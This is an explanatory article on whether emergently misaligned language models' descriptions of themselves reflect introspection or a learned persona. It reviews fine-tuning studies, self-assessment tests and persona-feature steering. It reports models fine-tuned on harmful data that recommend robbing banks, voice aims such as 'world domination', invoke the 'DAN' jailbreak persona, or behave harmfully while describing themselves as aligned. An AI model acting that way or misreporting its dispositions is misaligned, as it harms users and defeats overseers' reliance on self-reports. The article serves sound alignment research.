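# Introspection or learned persona in misaligned models' descriptions of themselves

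## What is the difference between reading one's own dispositions and inferring a persona?

A large language model is a program that continues text. The chat assistants that companies build on these models can answer questions about themselves, and anything a model states about itself, its traits or its likely behaviour is a self-report. Most self-reports are easy to explain. For example, an assistant names its maker because the maker trained it to. In 2025 and 2026, researchers described self-reports that are harder to explain. They trained well-behaved models further on a small set of harmful examples, and some of the resulting models correctly called themselves harmful, although the examples contained no description of the models. Researchers disagree about where these self-descriptions come from, and the answer affects how much anyone can learn about a model by asking it.

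*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes one such model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on risky financial advice. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it responds, until its answers resemble the examples. The new model then gave harmful answers to questions about stereotypes, discrimination and other matters far from finance. Next, the researchers described two AI systems to the model and asked which it more closely resembled. One challenges stereotypes and declines dangerous requests, while the other regards gender equality as unnecessary. In nearly every trial, the model correctly chose the misaligned system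 (misaligned means, roughly, acting against what a system's developers and users want).

Emergent misalignment is the spread of one bad habit into general bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the name in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes another example, in which the company's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model suggested freelancing and selling valuables, while the fine-tuned one listed robbing a bank first. The researchers then examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. They found a pattern in the activations that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding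 this pattern to a normal model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them. They called the pattern a "misaligned persona" feature, where a persona is the character that a model's answers express.

A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Betley and colleagues showed that models can put some learned dispositions into words. For instance, a model fine-tuned on risky choices between lotteries described its own predisposition as "risk-seeking". This ability to describe a behaviour that the training examples demonstrated but never named is called behavioural self-awareness. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) extended the finding to emergent misalignment by showing that GPT-4.1 models rated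 themselves as more harmful when their behaviour worsened. "Self-awareness" here refers only to the ability, and there are at least three candidate explanations for how the model does it.

### Three explanations of one correct answer

If fine-tuning has changed the processes in a model that produce harmful advice, and the question "are you aligned or misaligned?" triggers processing that draws on those changes, then the model has privileged access to its disposition. It is using information that an outsider with the same training data and record of behaviour could not use. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, writes that the lottery result requires models to use privileged access to their own internals. He also points to a later experiment in which training could change only a steering vector, a fixed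 direction added to the model's activations, and the model still described the resulting risk-seeking. This reasoning is appealing because no training example contained the word "risk-seeking", so the model's use of it must depend partly on what training changed.

Persona inference also depends on what training did to the model, which makes it hard to distinguish from reading one's own dispositions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain that a language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which requires it to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. Every fine-tuning example then works as evidence about who the Assistant is, because training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who gives reckless financial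 advice is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on such advice makes the Assistant more malicious, and it gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. When a user asks this Assistant whether it is misaligned, it answers as a malicious AI would. Weckauff and colleagues point out that it needs no access to its internal states to do so, though they leave open whether such access also plays a part. The self-description is a learned self-stereotype that comes with the role, and it is true because the same role governs the behaviour.

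A misaligned model's description of itself could also come from general knowledge of AI systems. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) concludes from a large prediction study that models' self-descriptions mostly reflect a theory of how AI assistants behave, with a flattering tilt when the question is about "you". For example, Llama 3.3 70B estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user, and then how often a capable AI assistant would. Both estimates were 0%. The models in the study had not undergone harmful fine-tuning, so applying this explanation to misaligned models takes an extra step. The usual picture of an AI assistant is favourable and would yield the answer "aligned". For general knowledge to yield "misaligned", fine-tuning must have made the model's picture of AI systems in general more negative, in which case the model should presumably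 call other AI systems misaligned about as readily as itself.

The three explanations differ in what an outsider would need to give the same answer as the model. If the model draws on general knowledge, the outsider needs to know nothing about this particular model. If it infers a persona, the fine-tuning examples or a good sample of its answers should be enough. If it has privileged access to its own dispositions, neither would be enough. The model could answer "misaligned" in all three cases, so a correct answer supports each explanation equally.

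Additional correct self-reports do little to show whether a model is reading its own dispositions or inferring a persona. Across a family of fine-tuned models, self-rated and measured harmfulness would rise together under persona inference too, because data that make a character behave worse tend to make it describe itself as worse. Incorrect self-reports don't settle the question either. When Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice, it became harmful but still identified with the aligned system each time. A defender of introspection can reply that the model has only patchy access to its dispositions. A defender of persona inference can reply, as Weckauff and colleagues suggest, that these data strengthened the traits behind harmful behaviour without much strengthening those behind self-description, and could add that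 many harmful characters think well of themselves.

Psychologists have debated a similar question about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations of their own behaviour. Shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings favoured the pair furthest to the right, and none of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain themselves using common theories of why anyone would act that way, and that observers who know only the situation give much the same explanations. Even a correct explanation may therefore come from a correct theory rather than from introspection. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the late 1960s and early 1970s, makes a similar claim about attitudes: where inner cues are weak, people infer what they feel from what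 they do, much as an observer would. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) place their view of models in this tradition, which holds that people understand themselves by applying the theory they use to understand others. The parallel is imperfect because Bem's subjects have seen themselves act, while a fine-tuned model in a new conversation has no access to its earlier answers and can draw only on what training left in its weights.

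### Four conditions on introspection

Some researchers want to reserve the word "introspection" for something like privileged access. Four conditions recur in their definitions, but no two of the main papers combine them in quite the same way.

Nobody disputes that the report should be accurate, within some tolerance for error. Many also require it to be grounded, which for Lindsey means that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. His example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model calling itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such systems). The model says this because it learned the phrase in training, not because it examined its own architecture. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) apply the idea to behaviour. They require the description to arise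 from the process it describes, and look for this by testing whether the report and the behaviour share a cause inside the model.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) sets a further condition, which does not depend on how a model arrives at a fact about itself. On its definition, a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. The report "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails this test, since the fact is likely to be in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could go either way. If the training data held many examples of negative feedback on the model's arithmetic, another model could draw the same conclusion from them; if not, the report might be introspective. The misaligned financial adviser looks a good deal like the model that received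 negative feedback, since a capable outsider who read its training examples might well guess what kind of model they produced.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter definition of introspection, under which the model's way of getting the information must be more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. They were answering Comșa and Shanahan, who require only an accurate report that is causally linked to the internal state. Comșa and Shanahan's test case was sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. A Gemini model met their definition when it correctly judged its temperature to be low from the plainness of its own recent text, because the temperature had shaped the text and the text had shaped the judgement. Song and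 colleagues object that a patient whose temperature is taken while he sleeps can correctly report a fever after being shown the thermometer, without having introspected. They then ran a broader version of the test on GPT and Gemini models. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always judged their temperature to be high, whatever it was. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it.

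The strictest condition, which "second-order" refers to, is that the report must rest on a representation of the model's own state, as a state. In Lindsey's thought experiment, someone stimulates the neurons that push a model towards the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about, and the model replies that it is thinking about love. The reply is accurate, the stimulated state caused it, and the model did not infer it from anything it had already written. But the model did not register the thought until it produced the word. Lindsey requires an internal representation of something like "a thought about love" before or during the report. He concedes that his own experiments, which insert a known concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything, support this only indirectly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a simple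 rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be highly reliable without monitoring the state as such.

| Definition | Accurate | Grounded | Out of an outsider's reach | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | required | required; any causal link will do | not required | not required |
| Atkinson and colleagues | required | required | not required | not required |
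| Binder and colleagues | required | not required | required, against a stronger model with the same training data | not required |
| Song and colleagues | more reliable than the outsider | not listed separately | required, at equal or lower computational cost | not required |
| Lindsey | required | required | in part: the causal link may not pass through the model's own output | required |
| Singh and colleagues | not listed separately | not listed separately | required: the input alone must not suffice | required |

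Real results meet some of these conditions and fail others. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers and found that each model did this better than a different model trained on the same facts. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but deny that it shows anything second-order, because a model could silently compute the answer it would give and then read off the property. They reach a more mixed verdict on an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices for a hundred fictional people, each with randomly chosen preferences. The model reported those preferences fairly accurately. An outsider could not have matched its reports from one conversation, but could have estimated the preferences by collecting the model's choices. It is also unclear whether the model monitored its own decisions, since fine-tuning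 may have stored a fact about the preferences that the model simply retrieved.

Stereotypes can't explain how a model accurately describes its random preferences, because no stock character comes with an arbitrary set of weights for the price and noise of a washing machine. A misaligned model's accurate description of itself is weaker evidence of introspection. The malicious AI is one of the best-known stock characters, so the model could much more easily describe itself correctly by drawing on that stereotype.

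The conditions also don't separate the three explanations neatly. Persona inference fails the outsider condition almost by definition, but it could pass the grounding condition. Suppose the pattern that OpenAI found in GPT-4o causes the model both to advise robbing a bank and to say "I am misaligned". The report would then be grounded, because it shares a cause with the behaviour, even though the model had inspected nothing and a reader of the training data could have predicted the report. A shared cause is therefore good evidence that a self-description is connected to behaviour, but weak evidence against a persona.

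*Introspection Adapters* (2026) separates trait introspection, the reporting of behaviours learned in training, from state introspection, the reporting of what is going on inside the model now. The stricter definitions of introspection mostly concern states, and Lindsey prefers the term "self-modeling" for claims about how a model would respond in some situation. "I am misaligned" is a claim about a trait. A model making this claim is not giving anyone reckless financial advice at that moment, so it has no harmful act to observe. To read the disposition, it would have to do something like simulate its reply to a tempting question, or draw on whatever lasting change in its weights makes harmful replies likely. If the same fine-tuning had also stored a label for the disposition, that label would produce the same correct answer, and might keep producing it after the disposition had changed.

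## How closely do misaligned models' self-descriptions match their behaviour?

To test whether a model's self-description is tied to the disposition it describes, Vaugrante and colleagues made three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) harmful, then made them well-behaved again, and asked them about themselves at each stage. On average, the models rated themselves as more harmful when they were, and as less harmful after further training had improved their behaviour. But the match was poor in some of the smaller models, and it broke down in half of the Qwen models that Weckauff and colleagues trained.

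### Making models harmful and then harmless again

Vaugrante and colleagues made one set of models harmful by training them on 800 trivia questions paired with wrong answers, and another by training them on 6,000 coding tasks paired with insecure code. They then retrained each model on the same kind of material with correct answers or secure code. None of this data described the model or asked it to assess itself. This produced 15 models: three originals, six misaligned and six realigned.

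The researchers scored each model on three measures, each from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). They measured harmfulness by giving the model 320 prompts meant to provoke stereotypes, insults or dangerous advice, collecting ten answers to each, and counting only the one a judge model rated most harmful. They measured intentions by offering the model two courses of action in hypothetical situations, such as telling the truth or misleading people when honesty conflicts with its objectives. They measured self-assessment by asking the model where it stood on six pairs of traits, including good or evil, honest or dishonest, and aligned or misaligned.

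The self-assessment questions came in four formats. In three, the model chose between two words, scored itself from 0 to 10, or rated how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described it. In the fourth, the prompt stated that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, then asked an unrelated question. A model that replied in German had in effect classed itself as harmful without stating anything about itself. The researchers varied which language went with which trait, so that a general preference for French or German would cancel out.

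The average self-assessment score was 0.04 for the original models, 0.53 for the misaligned models and 0.19 for the realigned ones. The corresponding scores for stated intentions were 0.02, 0.56 and 0.10. Harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 in the trivia models and 0.39 in the code models, then fell to 0.43 and 0.24 after realignment. Rank correlations, which show how similarly two measures order the 15 models (1 means an identical order), were 0.90 between harmfulness and intentions, 0.89 between intentions and self-assessment, and 0.79 between harmfulness and self-assessment.

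These averages conceal large differences between the models:

| GPT-4.1 model and training data | Harmfulness when misaligned | Harmfulness after realignment | Self-assessment when misaligned | Self-assessment after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, trivia | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Nano, trivia | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Full, code | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
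| Mini, code | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Nano, code | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

After realignment, harmfulness and self-assessment scores fell together in the full-size models (lower self-assessment scores are more favourable). In the nano trivia model, realignment cut the self-assessment score from 0.65 to 0.14 but barely reduced harmfulness. That model was still more harmful than the full-size code model had been at its worst, yet it rated itself far more favourably. The mini code model's behaviour improved a good deal, but its self-assessment score didn't change.

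Much of the 0.79 correlation therefore comes from the large differences between original, misaligned and realigned models. For the six realigned models alone, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.4, although six models are too few for a reliable figure. A trustworthy self-report would also be most useful for half-repaired models, because a developer might well assume that the repair had worked.

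The mismatch in the small trivia models may be less serious than it looks, because the harmfulness score reflects the worst of ten answers, while the self-assessment score averages over hundreds of replies. A realigned nano model that usually behaves well but gives a harmful answer one time in ten would score badly on harmfulness, and could still be right to call itself mostly harmless. The team analysed only the worst answers, so its results can't show whether this happened.

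Self-assessment scores near 0.5 are hard to interpret because a model that answered at random would score about that. The original models scored close to 0, so anything that made their answers more random would have raised their scores and looked like growing self-criticism. Vaugrante and colleagues note that the code models often produced random or irrelevant output, so confusion could account for part of their average self-assessment score of 0.38. The trivia models provide better evidence because they averaged 0.67 on self-assessment and chose the misaligned option in 90% of the intention scenarios, which random answering would not produce.

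Self-ratings may also be less stable than an average suggests. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 assigned characters. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave answers at either end of the scale 73% of the time, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Its repeated answers to the same question also varied more, although most of this increase appeared after training on secure code too. The models were playing characters rather than describing themselves, so this is only indirect evidence that an average self-rating may not reflect the steady view of a single persona.

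### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Weckauff and colleagues adapted the harmfulness test and the four self-assessment formats for their six fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. They also added a task in which the model chooses which of two AI systems it more closely resembles. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice picked the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of trials. Judged by the worst of ten answers to each question, these models responded harmfully to 87 to 93% of the test questions. Weckauff and colleagues call them coherent-persona models because their behaviour and self-description agree.

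The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice never picked the misaligned system, yet by the same worst-of-ten measure they responded harmfully to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions. The researchers call these inverted-persona models. The one trained on security advice was harmful on more questions than any coherent-persona model, so weaker misalignment can't be the whole explanation for how the Qwen models differ. Vaugrante and colleagues had suspected that it explained the difference between their code and trivia models.

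The word "inverted" somewhat overstates the contrast. On the four-format self-assessment, the inverted-persona models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, well above the original model's 0.04. The two-system task may have hidden a similar shift, because the researchers ran each of 150 items ten times and recorded the majority choice. A model that picked the misaligned system three times out of ten on every item would also have scored zero. When the team repeated the task with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the training domains split into the same two groups, but less sharply. The coherent-persona versions picked the misaligned system in 95%, 81% and 76% of trials, and the inverted-persona versions in 1%, 10% and 14%.

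**Recognising their own answers.** The researchers next showed each Qwen model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The coherent-persona models chose their own answer 88 to 99% of the time when that answer was highly harmful, but at about chance or below when it was mostly harmless. The insecure-code model chose 97% of its harmless answers and only 14% of its highly harmful ones.

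The design of the test weakens this result as independent confirmation of the split. The original Qwen model wrote each alternative to be the opposite of the real answer, so a harmful answer always appeared beside a harmless one. A model could therefore choose the option that matched its self-description without recognising its own writing.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. Tagade and colleagues showed models two summaries of a news article, one written by the model and the other by Anthropic's Claude, so harmfulness could not reveal which was which. Almost every misaligned model they tested, including Qwen 2.5 32B after training on risky financial or bad medical advice, identified its own summary at a rate close to chance. So the high scores in Weckauff and colleagues' test probably reflect the kind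 of answer a model associates with itself. Tagade and colleagues also asked each model "Who are you?" a hundred times, and most of the misaligned ones gave inconsistent answers that often did not name their real developer. A model with a "coherent" persona in Weckauff and colleagues' sense may therefore lack a stable identity.

**Predicting harmfulness scores.** In another experiment, each Qwen model predicted the harmfulness score, from 1 to 5, that a judge would give its answer to a question, once before answering and once when it could see its answer. All six models guessed too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones. The coherent-persona models did no better than the others.

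This doesn't show that the models lack information about themselves. Their answers to the same question vary between attempts, so even a model with perfect information about its own tendencies could predict only its average score. That prediction would be too high when the answer was mild and too low when it was very harmful. Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could produce the pattern. Random variation can't explain why the errors persisted when the model had its answer in view, but poor judgement of harm could. The models also made similar errors when rating other models' answers. If a model misjudges an answer it can see, its misjudgement of a future answer isn't good evidence about introspection.

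The team also recorded the models' activations during both kinds of task. For each model, they calculated a direction for harmful behaviour by taking the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers. They calculated a direction for self-assessment in the same way, using replies in which the model rated itself misaligned or aligned. The two directions were nearly orthogonal in every model. Classifiers trained to detect harmful answers from activations did not reliably predict self-assessment, and classifiers trained on self-assessment did not reliably detect harmful answers. The researchers suggest that models encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment independently, so fine-tuning can change one without the other.

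The evidence that behaviour and self-description are independent is weaker than it first appears. The directions were nearly orthogonal in the coherent-persona models too, so this can't explain why self-description failed to match behaviour only in the others. The researchers also compared paragraphs about crime or gender with single words, numbers or replies in a particular language. Such different outputs could produce different directions even if a single change in the model caused both. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are also usually close to orthogonal. The team describes the analysis as preliminary, and only experiments that alter a model's activations can test directly for a shared cause.

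In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen first on 600 examples in which an AI assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful advice about finance, medicine or sport. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers about as often. The self-ratings must therefore depend on something besides how often the models behave harmfully.

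### Does the match show introspection?

Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that their models have internal representations that track their own behavioural tendencies. They accept that harmful training might simply teach a model to describe itself as misaligned, without any introspection, but they offer two arguments against this being the full explanation.

Their main argument is that self-assessment improved after realignment, although the models were never trained on statements that they had become safer. Persona inference would also predict this, because it doesn't depend on explicit labels. If wrong answers are evidence that the Assistant is a malicious character, correct answers are evidence that it is a trustworthy one, so training on them should restore the usual Assistant and its usual self-description. The improvement does count against the idea that harmful training stored a fixed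 label that later training couldn't change.

Neither introspection nor persona inference easily explains the results for the small trivia models. If these models were introspecting accurately, their self-ratings of harmfulness should have stayed higher, unless the worst-of-ten measure exaggerates how harmful they still were. Persona inference could explain the results if the correct answers restored the Assistant's positive self-description faster than they removed its harmful behaviour, but the theory did not predict this.

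The team also argues that the change appeared across very different question formats, including one where the models answered by choosing a language. This makes it unlikely that the models had merely picked up a phrase such as "I am harmful", since answering in German requires no such phrase. But a model playing a malicious character would have the same reason to answer in German, because the rule assigns that language to harmful agents. The result is evidence that the self-description is flexible and general, but doesn't show whether that description comes from introspection or a learned persona. The strength of the change also varied by format, with the trivia models looking most misaligned when they chose between two words and least misaligned when they gave a number.

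The persona explanation fits the models' answers to open questions particularly well. When asked what they would do with complete freedom, the trivia models gave answers such as "World Domination" and "To create chaos". These are a fictional villain's ambitions, and it isn't obvious why a model would find them by inspecting its tendency to get quiz questions wrong. But a model could adopt a villain persona and also have some access to its own dispositions, so these answers don't rule out introspection.

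The persona explanation that Weckauff and colleagues favour fits their coherent-persona models, but it is harder to explain why the same reasoning fails for the inverted-persona models.

### What the split between domains rules out

The split is strong evidence against the idea that harmful fine-tuning always produces the same malicious character with a matching self-description. If it did, the security model should have identified with the misaligned system at least as readily as the financial model. The split also shows that a model can have a harmful disposition without reporting it. Any introspective access these models have either doesn't reach the disposition in half of the domains or doesn't determine what they say.

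The training domains may call up different characters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, distinguish between covert and overt harmful data. Insecure code is covert because the solutions contain security flaws that no comment admits to. Bad medical, financial and sports advice is overt because the harm is visible in the text. Perhaps overt data make the Assistant more like an openly malicious character, who admits what it is, while covert data make it more like a careless or deceitful one, who claims to be helpful. This would fit the four domains that Drake and Eberstadt studied. They didn't examine the bad legal and security advice, which is written as ordinary advice but produced models that call themselves aligned, so it is unclear whether the distinction explains all six cases.

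An inverted-persona model with a deceitful character may also have accurate information about itself and lie about it. The insecure-code model usually denied that it would write its own harmful answers, which a model might do because it is lying or because it mistakenly thinks well of itself. Neither the two-system task nor the recognition test can distinguish these explanations.

The character might also depend on how researchers train the model. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code and then asked it unrelated questions. When they used LoRA, which restricts how far the weights can change, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they adjusted all of the weights freely. They argue that becoming generally malicious is an easy way for a restricted model to fit the examples, while an unrestricted one can learn to write insecure code without changing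 its wider behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues used only LoRA, so their split may result partly from the method as well as the domains.

Others doubt that a persona is the right explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far test prompts lay from the harmful training examples in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that lay closer to those examples, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and training data. Models that had simply been told to act evil showed no consistent relationship between the two. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning spreads harmful behaviour outwards from the training examples, rather than giving the model a generally evil persona.

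Their theory suggests a simple explanation for the split. A question such as "are you aligned or misaligned?" may lie close to some training sets and far from others, so fine-tuning would change the answer in some models and leave the original, favourable answer in the rest. This would require neither a villain persona nor introspection. The explanation remains untested because Li and colleagues measured harmful answers rather than self-descriptions, and Weckauff and colleagues didn't measure distances.

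Li and colleagues also found that the format of the training data matters. They rewrote advice and conversation as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by about half on average, whichever way they converted the data. But format alone can't explain the split, because both groups of Qwen models include some that Weckauff and colleagues trained on advice.

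A useful next step, which neither team took, would be to give a capable outside model samples of the six training sets and ask it to predict which fine-tuned models would call themselves misaligned. If it predicted correctly, introspection would not be needed to explain the self-descriptions. If it failed, that would further weaken the case for persona inference, although the outside model might simply have misread the data.

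## How could a model correctly call itself misaligned without looking inward?

Persona inference can explain a correct self-description only if training on bad financial or medical advice can lead a model to say "I am misaligned" without examining itself. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, which treats each fine-tuning example as evidence about who the Assistant is, shows how this could happen. During pretraining, the first phase of training on huge amounts of text, a model learns which traits tend to go together, because predicting the next line of a novel or a forum argument requires some grasp of who is speaking. Marks and colleagues treat the model as holding a probability for each character that the Assistant might be. Each fine-tuning example consists of a request and a reply, and it raises the probability of the characters who would be likely to give that reply and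 lowers the probability of the rest.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposes a related idea, that a model learns from examples in its prompt by inferring a hidden theme they share. Short biographies, for instance, tend to move from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that has inferred the theme can predict what comes next. In fine-tuning, the examples change the model's weights instead of appearing in its prompt, so what the model infers carries over to conversations that don't include them.

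If researchers rewrite the insecure-code training examples so that users explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad misalignment largely disappears, because a helpful assistant would also comply with that request. Marks and colleagues compare this technique, called inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully on stage rather than for bullying. The result is some of the better evidence for their account, since the code is essentially the same in both cases and only the implied motive changes.

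### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and have not been measured in a real model. Suppose the Assistant could be one of two characters, a malicious one with probability 0.02 or a careless one with probability 0.98. The malicious character gives harmful answers 60% of the time and the careless one 20%. The malicious character is therefore three times as likely to produce a harmful training example, so by Bayes' rule each such example triples the odds that the Assistant is malicious. Those odds start at 1 to 49. Five harmful examples multiply them by 3⁵ = 243, to about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.83.

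The model now behaves as a mixture of the two characters, 83% malicious and 17% careless. It gives harmful answers about 53% of the time (0.83 × 60% + 0.17 × 20%). If the malicious character calls itself misaligned 90% of the time and the careless one 5%, the model calls itself misaligned about 76% of the time (0.83 × 90% + 0.17 × 5%).

| | Malicious character | Careless character | Model before the five examples | Model after them |
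|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a harmful answer | 60% | 20% | 21% | 53% |
| Calls itself misaligned | 90% | 5% | 7% | 76% |

None of the five examples described the Assistant, and the calculation didn't use any information about how the model produces harmful answers. The self-description changed because the model had learned from pretraining text how malicious characters talk about themselves. It became more accurate because the probability of the malicious character determines both rows of the table.

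The self-description also changed more than the behaviour, by 69 percentage points compared with 32, because these two characters differ more in what they say about themselves than in what they do. A self-report could therefore be a more sensitive sign of harmful training than a behavioural test, for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

Training on harmless answers lowers the odds of the malicious character. It gives such answers 40% of the time and the careless character gives them 80% of the time, so each one halves the odds, and eight undo the effect of the five harmful ones. If the users had asked for harmful answers and both characters would have complied equally often, the examples would not favor either character, and the probability would stay at 0.02. This arithmetic describes how training changes a model's outputs, and may not correspond to any calculation inside the model. In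 practice, a model has a vast range of characters to draw on and thousands of examples to learn from.

### Conclusions that the training data never state

The example assumes that a model can infer a trait from a set of answers that never name it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that the training data imply but never state, without having those data in the prompt. Early experiments started with descriptions and tested behaviour. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested whether models fine-tuned on descriptions of fictional chatbots would act on those descriptions without first writing out their reasoning. The models failed with ordinary fine-tuning but succeeded when the training data included paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better. In the best-known case, a model that had read that a chatbot named Pangolin speaks German replied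 in German when prompted as Pangolin, although it had seen no German replies from Pangolin in training.

A year later, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained models without the descriptions, so they had to infer facts from clues scattered across many training documents, none of which was enough on its own. In one task, a model learned how far an unidentified place was from various known cities, and could then answer questions about the food people eat there. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) lists the model that called itself risk-seeking after training on lottery choices as another example of this ability.

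This grouping weakens the argument that the lottery result requires privileged access. The model learned about the food of a distant city without introspection, by combining clues during training and storing the result. It could have learned about the Assistant's taste for risk in the same way, from the Assistant's choices. A defender of introspection can fairly answer that the two cases differ because training on the lottery choices changed the model's own behaviour as well as its knowledge, so the description could have come from the new disposition. Out-of-context reasoning shows that a model can describe itself correctly without introspection, but it doesn't show that a particular model did so.

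### Characters inside the model

If fine-tuning works by making a malicious character more likely, researchers should be able to find traces of that character in the model and change its behaviour by acting on them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on pretraining text so that its features would reflect what GPT-4o had learned before it became an assistant. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning, and steered the model with each to see which affected its behaviour.

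Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the strongest was the one the team named "toxic persona", also called the "misaligned persona" feature. It also responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. Amplifying the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Suppressing it removed almost all the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but OpenAI reports that it removed less in the model trained on bad legal information. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The activity rose noticeably even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment.

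Several of the other features concern sarcasm, such as long passages of mock advice that recommend the opposite of common sense. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature could increase those errors. Self-descriptions are therefore harder to interpret, because a sarcastic character may say "I am evil" as a joke, and a researcher who compares the statement with the model's harmful answers would still score it as correct.

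The nearest thing to a self-description in these experiments came from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers. Before this training, the model's written reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes named another character, such as "AntiGPT", "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak) or a "bad boy" persona. The model couldn't have copied these characters from the reward, which was only a score for each attempt. The names come from the internet and, like the trivia models' talk of world domination, seem to belong to a stock character.

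Later work on smaller open models mostly supports this picture. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning of four models strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for text that activated these features found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on requests and replies generated from the same content did. The persona account can explain this difference, because a villainous reply in the Assistant's place is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's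 character than a story about a villain.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct process identical replies under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in activations reflected the speaker's character. This difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Removing this component from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

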